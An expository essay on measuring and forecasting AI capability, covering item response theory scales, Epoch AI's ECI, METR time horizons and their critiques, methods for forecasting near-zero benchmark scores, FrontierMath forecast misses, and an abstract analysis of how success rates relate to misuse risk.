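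The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the next gain will equal the gain between the last two models in the table. On the θ scale, the next model has an ability of 3 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 3. On the e^θ scale, the next model reaches 12.06, which corresponds to a θ of only 2.49 and a 38% chance on the same item. Later results can show which forecast was better, so a scale on which trends stay straight is useful for forecasting even if nobody can prove that its units are equal.

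### Rasch's case for equal units

Followers of Rasch argue that answers to test items can define equal steps of ability if the items fit his model. They measure ability against the items, much as a shopkeeper measures goods against weights.

Suppose model 1 has a 50% chance on an easy item and model 2 has a 50% chance on a hard one. The hard item's extra difficulty exactly cancels model 2's extra ability over model 1. If model 2 has a 73% chance on the easy item and model 3 has a 73% chance on the hard one, the same extra difficulty cancels model 3's extra ability over model 2, so the two gaps in ability are equal. This argument uses only success rates, which stay the same if the ability scale changes. If Rasch's formula holds, every pair of items gives consistent results.

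The argument fails when items have unequal slopes. Suppose an easy item has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and a hard item has difficulty 1 and slope 0.5. A model's chance of solving the easy item rises from 50% to 88% as its ability goes from 0 to 1. The same rise on the hard item takes an increase in ability from 1 to 5. By this measure, the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 5. If both items had slope 1, it would be as large as the step from 1 to 2.

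AI benchmarks have very unequal slopes, so this argument can't show that the ECI has equal units. Its unit comes from the assumption that every benchmark curve is logistic. Researchers can test whether some scale makes all the curves logistic at once, but preferring that scale to a stretched one is still a choice. They could also follow Rasch's school and drop the questions that don't fit. Equal steps on the resulting scale would be equal steps in the log-odds of answering the remaining questions correctly, but they may not be equal steps in mathematics or programming ability.

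### Michell's objection and Mokken's alternative

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume ability is a quantity, like length, without testing whether it is. He also points out a paradox in the case for Rasch's model. The model's equal units come from randomness in the answers, so removing that noise would destroy the unit. If answers involved no chance, each test-taker would solve every item up to some difficulty and fail every harder one, and the table of answers would show only the order of people and items.

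Tests of AI agents partly resemble this situation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of about 50% at that length mostly reflects differences between tasks.

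A defender of Rasch can reply that real answers do vary, and that a theory should describe test-takers as they are. This reply is somewhat persuasive for AI models, because researchers can observe the variation directly by running the same model on the same task many times. But the unit might still change on a different set of tasks.

Rob Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, took a more cautious approach in 1971. His basic model assumes nothing about the shape of the response curves except that they never fall as ability rises. A stricter version adds that the curves don't cross, so that the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. These assumptions are enough to rank test-takers by their number of right answers, but not to measure the gaps between them. An analyst who accepts only Mokken's assumptions can report that a new AI model is the best so far, but not that progress has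 sped up.

### School tests linked across years

Schools faced the same difficulty in measuring how much pupils learn from one year to the next. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so test publishers give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and use these to link the results into one long scale. The ECI links old and new AI benchmarks in much the same way, using models tested on more than one benchmark.

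Under an older method by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, pupils' scores on American achievement tests typically spread out as the pupils got older. When publishers switched to item response theory in the 1980s, the spread in some test series shrank with age instead. This can happen without any change in which questions each pupil can answer. In an invented example, each year group has a weaker and a stronger pupil, one unit of θ apart.

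| School year | Abilities (θ) | Gap in θ | Gap in e^(θ/2) | Gap in −e^(−θ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.14 |

All three columns of gaps come from increasing functions of the same ability, so a politician could pick a column to argue that schools preserve, widen or narrow inequality. But on every scale, the stronger pupil in year 3 is level with the weaker pupil in year 5, a comparison a parent can use without an interval scale.

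### METR's time horizon

METR avoids an abstract unit by measuring difficulty in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times. It then runs each AI model on each task several times and fits the formula

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by task.

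The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the longest horizons are now about one working week and double roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. In METR's original data, horizons doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase per year.

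METR had warned in May that its old set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so the update includes much longer tasks. The exponential trend describes tasks with checkable answers, but the update also tests judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

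#### One trend, two shapes

The time horizon rises exponentially while the ECI rises in roughly a straight line, yet scores on the two are closely correlated. Both trends can hold because METR's measure of ability is the logarithm of the horizon, h. If ln h rises steadily, h grows exponentially. When the ECI rises 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about 4 ECI points. At the earlier rates of 6 points a year and a doubling every seven months, it corresponds to 3.5.

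Someone who treats the horizon itself as ability gets strange results:

| Model | 50% horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 289 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took about two and a half months. It was larger than all previous progress in AI when measured in minutes, but about a fifth of the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 when measured in doublings.

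### Is every tenfold increase the same?

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the time horizon looks like an equal gain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether it is one, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could bend to fit the data.

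The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took people 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The word "easier" here assumes a logistic ability scale, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption alone. Nguyen and Fithian also compared success rates at seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the success rates of models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes were much closer than those of models separated by other jumps of comparable size. Success rates don't depend on the choice of ability scale, so this is good evidence that the early jump was small.

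The new curves predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures, though the advantage came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat stretch may reflect the tasks METR happened to include at those lengths more than it reflects AI in general.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time. After a linear rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on a Rasch scale better than it tracks the task lengths in its labels. The two would diverge if the relationship between difficulty and task length had another flat or unusually steep stretch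 among longer tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the regular growth over time is an empirical finding.

### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

In March 2026, METR checked how its estimates changed under other reasonable assumptions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

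| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Use other curve shapes | Falls by up to about 35% |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Falls by 10% to 15% |
| Adjust for errors in human times | Falls by 25% to 40%, very uncertain |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |

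In the last row, better results counterintuitively produce a lower 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles. METR also found that giving all models the same slope predicted unseen results better than its standard method.

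Most of these changes fall within METR's reported uncertainty, which is very large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included people's failed attempts and the uncertainty in human times, and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate doesn't change.

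An error that varies with task length would change the measured growth rate. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, who finished them faster than typical professionals would have. If the recorded time were proportional to the typical time raised to the power of 0.8, a true doubling time of four months would appear as five. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

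### Lewis's argument against any vertical axis

Better timing would not resolve Gregory Lewis's objection, made in August 2026, that AI capability has no good vertical axis. To draw conclusions about how fast AI is improving, an analyst needs test results that measure some underlying trait in equal units, and that trait must correspond in equal units to the capability people care about. If these relationships are only loose, the results can still rank AI systems correctly, but they can't show how large the gaps between them are.

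Lewis goes through the available measures and finds a break in each:

- Benchmark accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, and a point in the middle can stand for any amount of capability.
- Elo ratings have a real meaning as odds of winning. But a model that wins 1,000 coding contests for every one it loses isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.
- The ECI resembles IQ. It summarises results on many tests well, but the assumed logistic curve sets the distances between models.
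- Loss resembles human reaction time, which has exact units and some relation to intelligence, though not a proportional one.
- Time horizons have a true zero and real units, but those are units of human time.

Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder relative to that person's ability. If so, steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in time horizons because of how people work, whatever happens inside the models. Studies of how long people take on tests support the general idea, since completion times tend to follow a bell curve only after researchers take their logarithms.

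METR's raw scores fit this account too. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks. The times humans take on these tasks range from about one second to somewhat under 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, a model would gain about 6 points with each one. The same data therefore form a straight line when the chart shows scores and an exponential when it shows hours.

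This argument refutes the claim that ability itself is growing exponentially, but not the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete is. Task length is measured in hours, which have a clear meaning for anyone who pays for labour by the hour.

### The dispute over 2024

In Epoch AI's data, ECI progress rose from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain both accelerations, though many readers take their agreement as confirmation that progress sped up.

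From 2024, researchers introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. By Lewis's calculation, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The index may have shifted towards reasoning models' strengths, so that the same overall progress added more points. METR's set of tasks also combines two kinds. The shortest tasks are single actions, and most of the others need many steps, which should make their slopes steeper. Score growth sped up at about the point where models moved from the single-action tasks to the multi-step ones.

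Steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't speed up the ECI, because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, but they could if the fit underestimated the differences between slopes. The version Lewis examined included a penalty that shrank the slopes. Removing it raised the estimated steepness of the new benchmarks from 1.5 times that of the old ones to about twice. If nothing else in the fit changed, correcting for this would lower the recent rate from 14 points a year to about 10.5. That is still well above 6 points a year, so the tilt towards reasoning would have to explain the rest, and nobody has measured how large that tilt is.

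The evidence on METR's tasks is also incomplete. Nguyen and Fithian allowed each task its own difficulty when they estimated abilities, and their estimates still match METR's published horizons, so unevenly spaced difficulties probably didn't cause the acceleration. But their formula gives every task the same slope, so it can't test Lewis's explanation. If some tasks have steeper slopes, a formula with equal slopes stretches the ability scale where those tasks lie. METR lists separate slopes for each task among the changes it has not yet tried.

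In the earlier example, combining ten steps into one task made the rise from 20% to 80% about 1.4 times as steep. An effect of that size would explain only part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6, a factor of 1.9.

There are two possible explanations for why WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points to its unusual restrictions, while Lewis points out that it is a single test with a shallow slope and no join between old and new material. A fairer test would give models from 2022 to 2026 one large set of tasks whose type and slope stayed the same across the whole range of difficulty. Until then, the acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain. Lewis also calls the alternative explanation far from conclusive.

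Reasoning models brought a large change in mathematics that is visible in success rates, without an ability scale. Scores on the mock AIME competition rose from 6% to 77% within ten weeks.

### Reasons to use the scales anyway

Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI, but it treats a change in the index's trend as a sign of a real change in the pace of progress. Straight lines fitted to early ECI scores predicted later ones well, which supports this reading. So does Lewis's concession that using other plausible curves in place of the logistic would change small gaps between models but leave the broad picture much the same. Analysts can therefore trust a large, lasting change of pace on the ECI more than a comparison of two neighbouring gaps.

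METR uses time mainly because the time a person needs for one of its tasks predicts whether AI will succeed at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) adds that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, so task length is a natural measure of what limits them. METR also found that an exponential fitted the growth of time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Hours are also easier for readers to understand than ECI points.

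Nguyen and Fithian, however, cite research in which the time humans take on a task predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They call METR's approach "capability anchoring" and point out that researchers could anchor ability to any outside measure that predicts difficulty; for robots, the best measure may not be time.

#### Money

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, in a unit everyone uses, though not how much more capable the model is. But prices and revenue also depend on competition, habits and how quickly companies adopt new tools. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while the effect on employment has been hard to detect. METR's studies of programmers found a 20% slowdown when horizons were about one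 hour and a 20% speed-up when they were about five hours, with many caveats about the second figure.

#### Real work

Companies can also measure how often AI completes the jobs their own staff give it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores. For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

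Part of this gap arises because the last comparison sets the best model from any company against work done with OpenAI's or Google's models, and because the 26.7 hours is an estimate from another index. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, so we would expect a large gap in this direction.

The growth rates matter more than the size of the gap. If real work were always 33 times harder than METR's tasks, horizons on both would double at the same pace. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If that difference persists, each doubling on METR's tasks will correspond to less progress on real work than the one before. Five months of data from one company are not enough to establish that.

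### A policy that depends on the unit

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the rate of AI progress, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes. The threshold is met when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing that research. Cotra concludes from METR's report on Anthropic that the company has probably already crossed this threshold.

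METR estimates that progress on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but is unsure of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That figure assumes that AECI points above the October level are worth the same as points below it, which can't be determined from benchmark answers. The speed-up would be 2.1-fold if each of the newer points were worth 10% more, and 1.7-fold if each were worth 10% less.

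A company could measure how much AI help speeds up model development even if equal steps on its ability scale aren't equal gains. It could have two teams improve the same starting model, one with AI help and one without, and time how long each takes to reach the same level of ability. If the team with AI help took half as long, it would be twice as fast whichever ability scale the company used.

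## Forecasting a success rate that is still near zero

People who want to prepare for a new AI ability, especially a dangerous one, need a forecast before any model has it, when every score may still be zero. A score of zero limits how high a model's success rate can be but not how low, so forecasters have looked for ways to get more information from models that fail.

### What a zero rules out

The chance that a model with success rate p fails 50 independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest success rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

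p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The log-odds of 5.8% are ln(0.058/0.942), or −2.8. The model's true log-odds could equally be −10, a success rate of about 1 in 22,000, because a model that weak would almost certainly fail all 50 attempts too.

On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year raises log-odds by about 3 a year (0.21 × 14). Models starting from log-odds of −2.8 would reach 50%, where log-odds are 0, in about 11 months (2.8/3 years). Models starting from −10 would need about three years and four months (10/3 years).

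More failures push back the earliest plausible date:

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Log-odds | Earliest time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | −2.8 | 11 months |
| 500 | 0.60% | −5.1 | 20 months |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | −7.4 | 30 months |
| 50,000 | 0.0060% | −9.7 | 39 months |

Ten times as many attempts, if all fail, make the earliest date for a 50% success rate only about nine months later. Failures alone never give a latest date, but a single success does. One success in 50 attempts gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6% for the current success rate. At the same pace, the rate would reach 50% in nine months to two and a half years.

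*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a current benchmark with scores in this range. AI systems have to prove or disprove, within a fixed budget, 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The 95% interval for its success rate is 0.4% to 10%. If log-odds rise by 3 a year, models would solve half of such problems in nine months to two years. This could take much longer if the problems vary widely in difficulty, because log-odds would then rise more slowly.

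### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures very small success rates that would otherwise be recorded as zero. Its method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until one or two are right, or until it reaches a cap such as 100,000 attempts. The number of right answers divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. Easy questions need few attempts, which leaves more computation for the hard ones.

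The researchers trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. They fitted curves to the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used those curves to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Actual | Predicted with one curve for the whole test | Predicted with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
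| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

An ordinary test would probably have scored the last two tasks as zero, so these are good predictions. But they didn't extrapolate far, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times its training compute.

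A longer forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. Hu and colleagues used

success rate = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to the data. They derived it by applying the power law for loss to every token of the right answer, assuming that the loss has no floor and that all the tokens improve at the same speed. A forecaster who instead expects log-odds to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of model size can agree about two small models and disagree completely about larger ones:

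| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' curve | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 91% |

The curve also failed on some real tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success rates accelerated more than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after up to 100,000 attempts per question.

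Multi-step tasks can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows their formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a mechanism that starts out weaker but improves faster eventually takes over. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had more constants to adjust, and nobody looked inside the models to check. If the explanation is right, a small model's rare successes may come from a different mechanism than a large model's frequent ones, and more sampling wouldn't reveal the difference.

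PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small gains. Another option is to test small models on an easier task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who looked for simpler tasks whose scores correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. This approach assumes the correlation will hold for larger models.

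### Fine-tuning small models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. It can raise a model above chance on a test it would otherwise fail. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to predict when larger models would pass the same test without fine-tuning.

The researchers started with copies of OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in training. These copies scored at or near chance on four tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The researchers fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data and plotted accuracy against loss. Each plot was flat until loss fell to a certain point, and then rose. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in weaker copies. The researchers fitted a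 curve to this shift and extended it to predict where the rise would begin with only the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions then showed where the rise actually began. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. To find out how early the method worked, the researchers repeated it without the best of the small copies. They could predict the rise from models with 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about six months to a year of warning.

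The warning is less precise than it seems. With the Chinchilla constants, lowering loss by 0.1 from its level at 10²² operations takes about five times the compute. A prediction that missed by 0.1 could therefore count as a success and still be off by a larger multiple of compute than the longest lead. Many of the errors were much smaller than that, however.

Snell and colleagues assume that as loss falls, accuracy stays flat until it reaches a corner, then rises in a straight line. In item response theory, the apparent corner is only roughly where the gains become large enough to see. The method also uses loss to measure ability, so reinforcement learning could produce an ability much earlier than the method predicts. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents do.

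They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. The best Llama 2 model had a success rate of 0.16% on it. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so this forecast remains untested.

### Extrapolating from the most likely failures

Some success rates are near zero because a model rarely does something it can do. If one query in a million triggers a harmful reply, that reply probably won't occur in a test of a thousand queries, but it will occur once the model has answered many millions.

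*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. The method assumes that the highest probability, suitably transformed, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a different sample of test queries can change the forecast. The forecast may also fail to account for a kind of query that was absent from the test.

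This method forecasts what happens when more people use the same model, not what a stronger model will be able to do.

### Forecasting general ability first

A forecaster can also predict how general ability will grow and then convert that prediction into a benchmark score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the best models' Chatbot Arena Elo ratings against release date, and a logistic curve to benchmark scores against Elo rating.

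They compared six methods on past results from 38 models. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points with the Elo method and 12.5 with direct prediction from release dates. A method that replaced Elo with the main factor extracted from benchmark scores, as in observational scaling laws, did slightly better at 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores it required.

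Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Cybench tests hacking. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
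|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method's forecasts were too high on the first benchmark and too low on the other two. The RE-Bench comparison is rough, because the forecast assumed simple agent software and the result covers only five of the seven tasks. Still, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, and models did so about a year earlier. They had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because nearly all their data came from models without extended reasoning.

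None of these benchmarks started near zero, where scores would give the method much less information. If a model with an ECI of 150 scores 1% on a new test, models would reach 50% at an ECI of 172 if the slope is 0.21, or 207 if it is 0.08. At 14 ECI points a year, that would take 1.6 or 4.1 years. When every score is close to zero, the data barely distinguish between the two slopes. Ho and colleagues see the same difficulty in earlier work by David Owen, who found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

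### The misses on FrontierMath

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September 2026.

The miss was 62 percentage points. In log-odds, 32% is −0.75 and 94% is 2.75, so the miss was 3.5, or about fourteen months of progress at 3 log-odds a year.

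Part of the miss comes from a change in the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, it corrected or removed 42% of them. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that this raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right, a score of 32% on the old test corresponds to 48% on the sound problems. That reduces the miss to 46 points, or 2.8 in log-odds, so the revision would explain about a fifth of the original miss in log-odds.

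Todd gives two other reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71 in log-odds) is about as large as one from 10% to 20% (0.81).

#### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which mathematicians built from their own research. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, as henry reports, and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The score had risen by about 93 percentage points, or 6.6 in log-odds.

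The test changed during those fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that models received ten times as many tokens per problem from November 2025, and that Epoch AI fixed the scoring of two problems in January. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

The measured rise in log-odds is also imprecise because there are so few problems. A score of 97.6% means one mistake on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. A second mistake would have lowered the score to 95.1% and the log-odds by 0.7. These complications don't change the main result that models went from failing almost every problem to solving almost every one.

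### Would log-odds have given better forecasts?

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 extended that year's trend on FrontierMath to September 2026. The best score had risen over the year to 40.7%, from either 2% or 24%, depending on whether the forecaster counted a result for o3 that OpenAI had measured with its own methods.

| Score at the start of 2025 | Forecast from points | Forecast from log-odds | Result |
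|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% | 94% |

Using log-odds improves the forecast greatly when it starts from the lower score, but hardly at all when it starts from the higher one. The starting score affects the forecast more than the scale does.

On Tier 4, forecasts in log-odds do better than forecasts in percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 19%. If the rise from 5% in July 2025 is extended to September 2026, the forecast is 54% in percentage points and 91% in log-odds. But the 19% score had a standard error of 6 points. The log-odds forecast would have been 67% if the score had been 13%, and 97% if it had been 25%. Small errors in low scores can therefore become large errors in the forecast.

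These examples favour log-odds because progress on FrontierMath surprised people. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025, made a year earlier, was 40%, which was almost exactly right. A forecaster who assumed a rise of 3 log-odds would have predicted 29% from a starting score of 2%, or 86% from 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high, and some participants argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

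A logarithmic scale also doesn't help if the assumed pace is wrong. In January 2026, Cotra used doublings to forecast METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

Most of the difference between these numbers comes from the doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, the horizon would reach 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and 60 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's November figure of about one working week (roughly 40 hours) is well above Cotra's first median, at the top of the original range, and far below the revised forecast.

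A straight line on the ECI did much better. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, and continuing at that pace gives 166 in September 2026. Astra scored 166, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports. (Epoch AI has re-estimated the earlier scores since then, so a forecaster in 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.)

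Converting that ability into a Tier 4 score was harder. The curve described earlier, which gives 50% at an ECI of 161.6 and 95% at 176, predicts about 71% for a model at 166. A forecaster could therefore have predicted general ability to within a point and still have been 27 percentage points too low on the benchmark. Lee gives Astra a separate mathematics score of 170, which would raise the prediction to 85% if the two scales have the same units. The corrections to the test may account for some of the remaining gap.

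## Forecasting when a capability becomes dangerous

A forecast of harm has to account for a model's success rate, the consequences of a failed attempt, and how many attempts an attacker can make. An ability can therefore become dangerous long before or long after its benchmark score jumps.

### How harm depends on the success rate

For crimes where failure has few consequences and one success is enough, even a low success rate matters. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A low rate matters less for crimes where failure has serious consequences. For example, an attacker who must complete ten operations without a mistake needs a high success rate on each one.

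| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | about 0 |
| 1% | 63% | about 0 |
| 10% | nearly 100% | about 0 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

Suppose an attacker gains G from a success and loses F from a failure. An attempt with success rate p is worthwhile on average if p·G is greater than (1 − p)·F, so the odds of success, p/(1 − p), must exceed F/G. A success rate of 1% is enough if the loss from a failure is a hundredth of the gain from a success, but the attacker needs just over 99% if the loss is a hundred times the gain.

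On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, where log-odds rise by about 3 a year, models would take about three years to go from 1% to 99%. The visible jump from 20% to 80% would start 13 months after they pass 1% and end 13 months before they reach 99%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If a model always succeeds against 1% of targets and never against the rest, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target have only a 1% chance of succeeding, while one attempt on each of 100 such targets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low success rate is more useful to a criminal who will take any victim than to a spy who needs one particular system.

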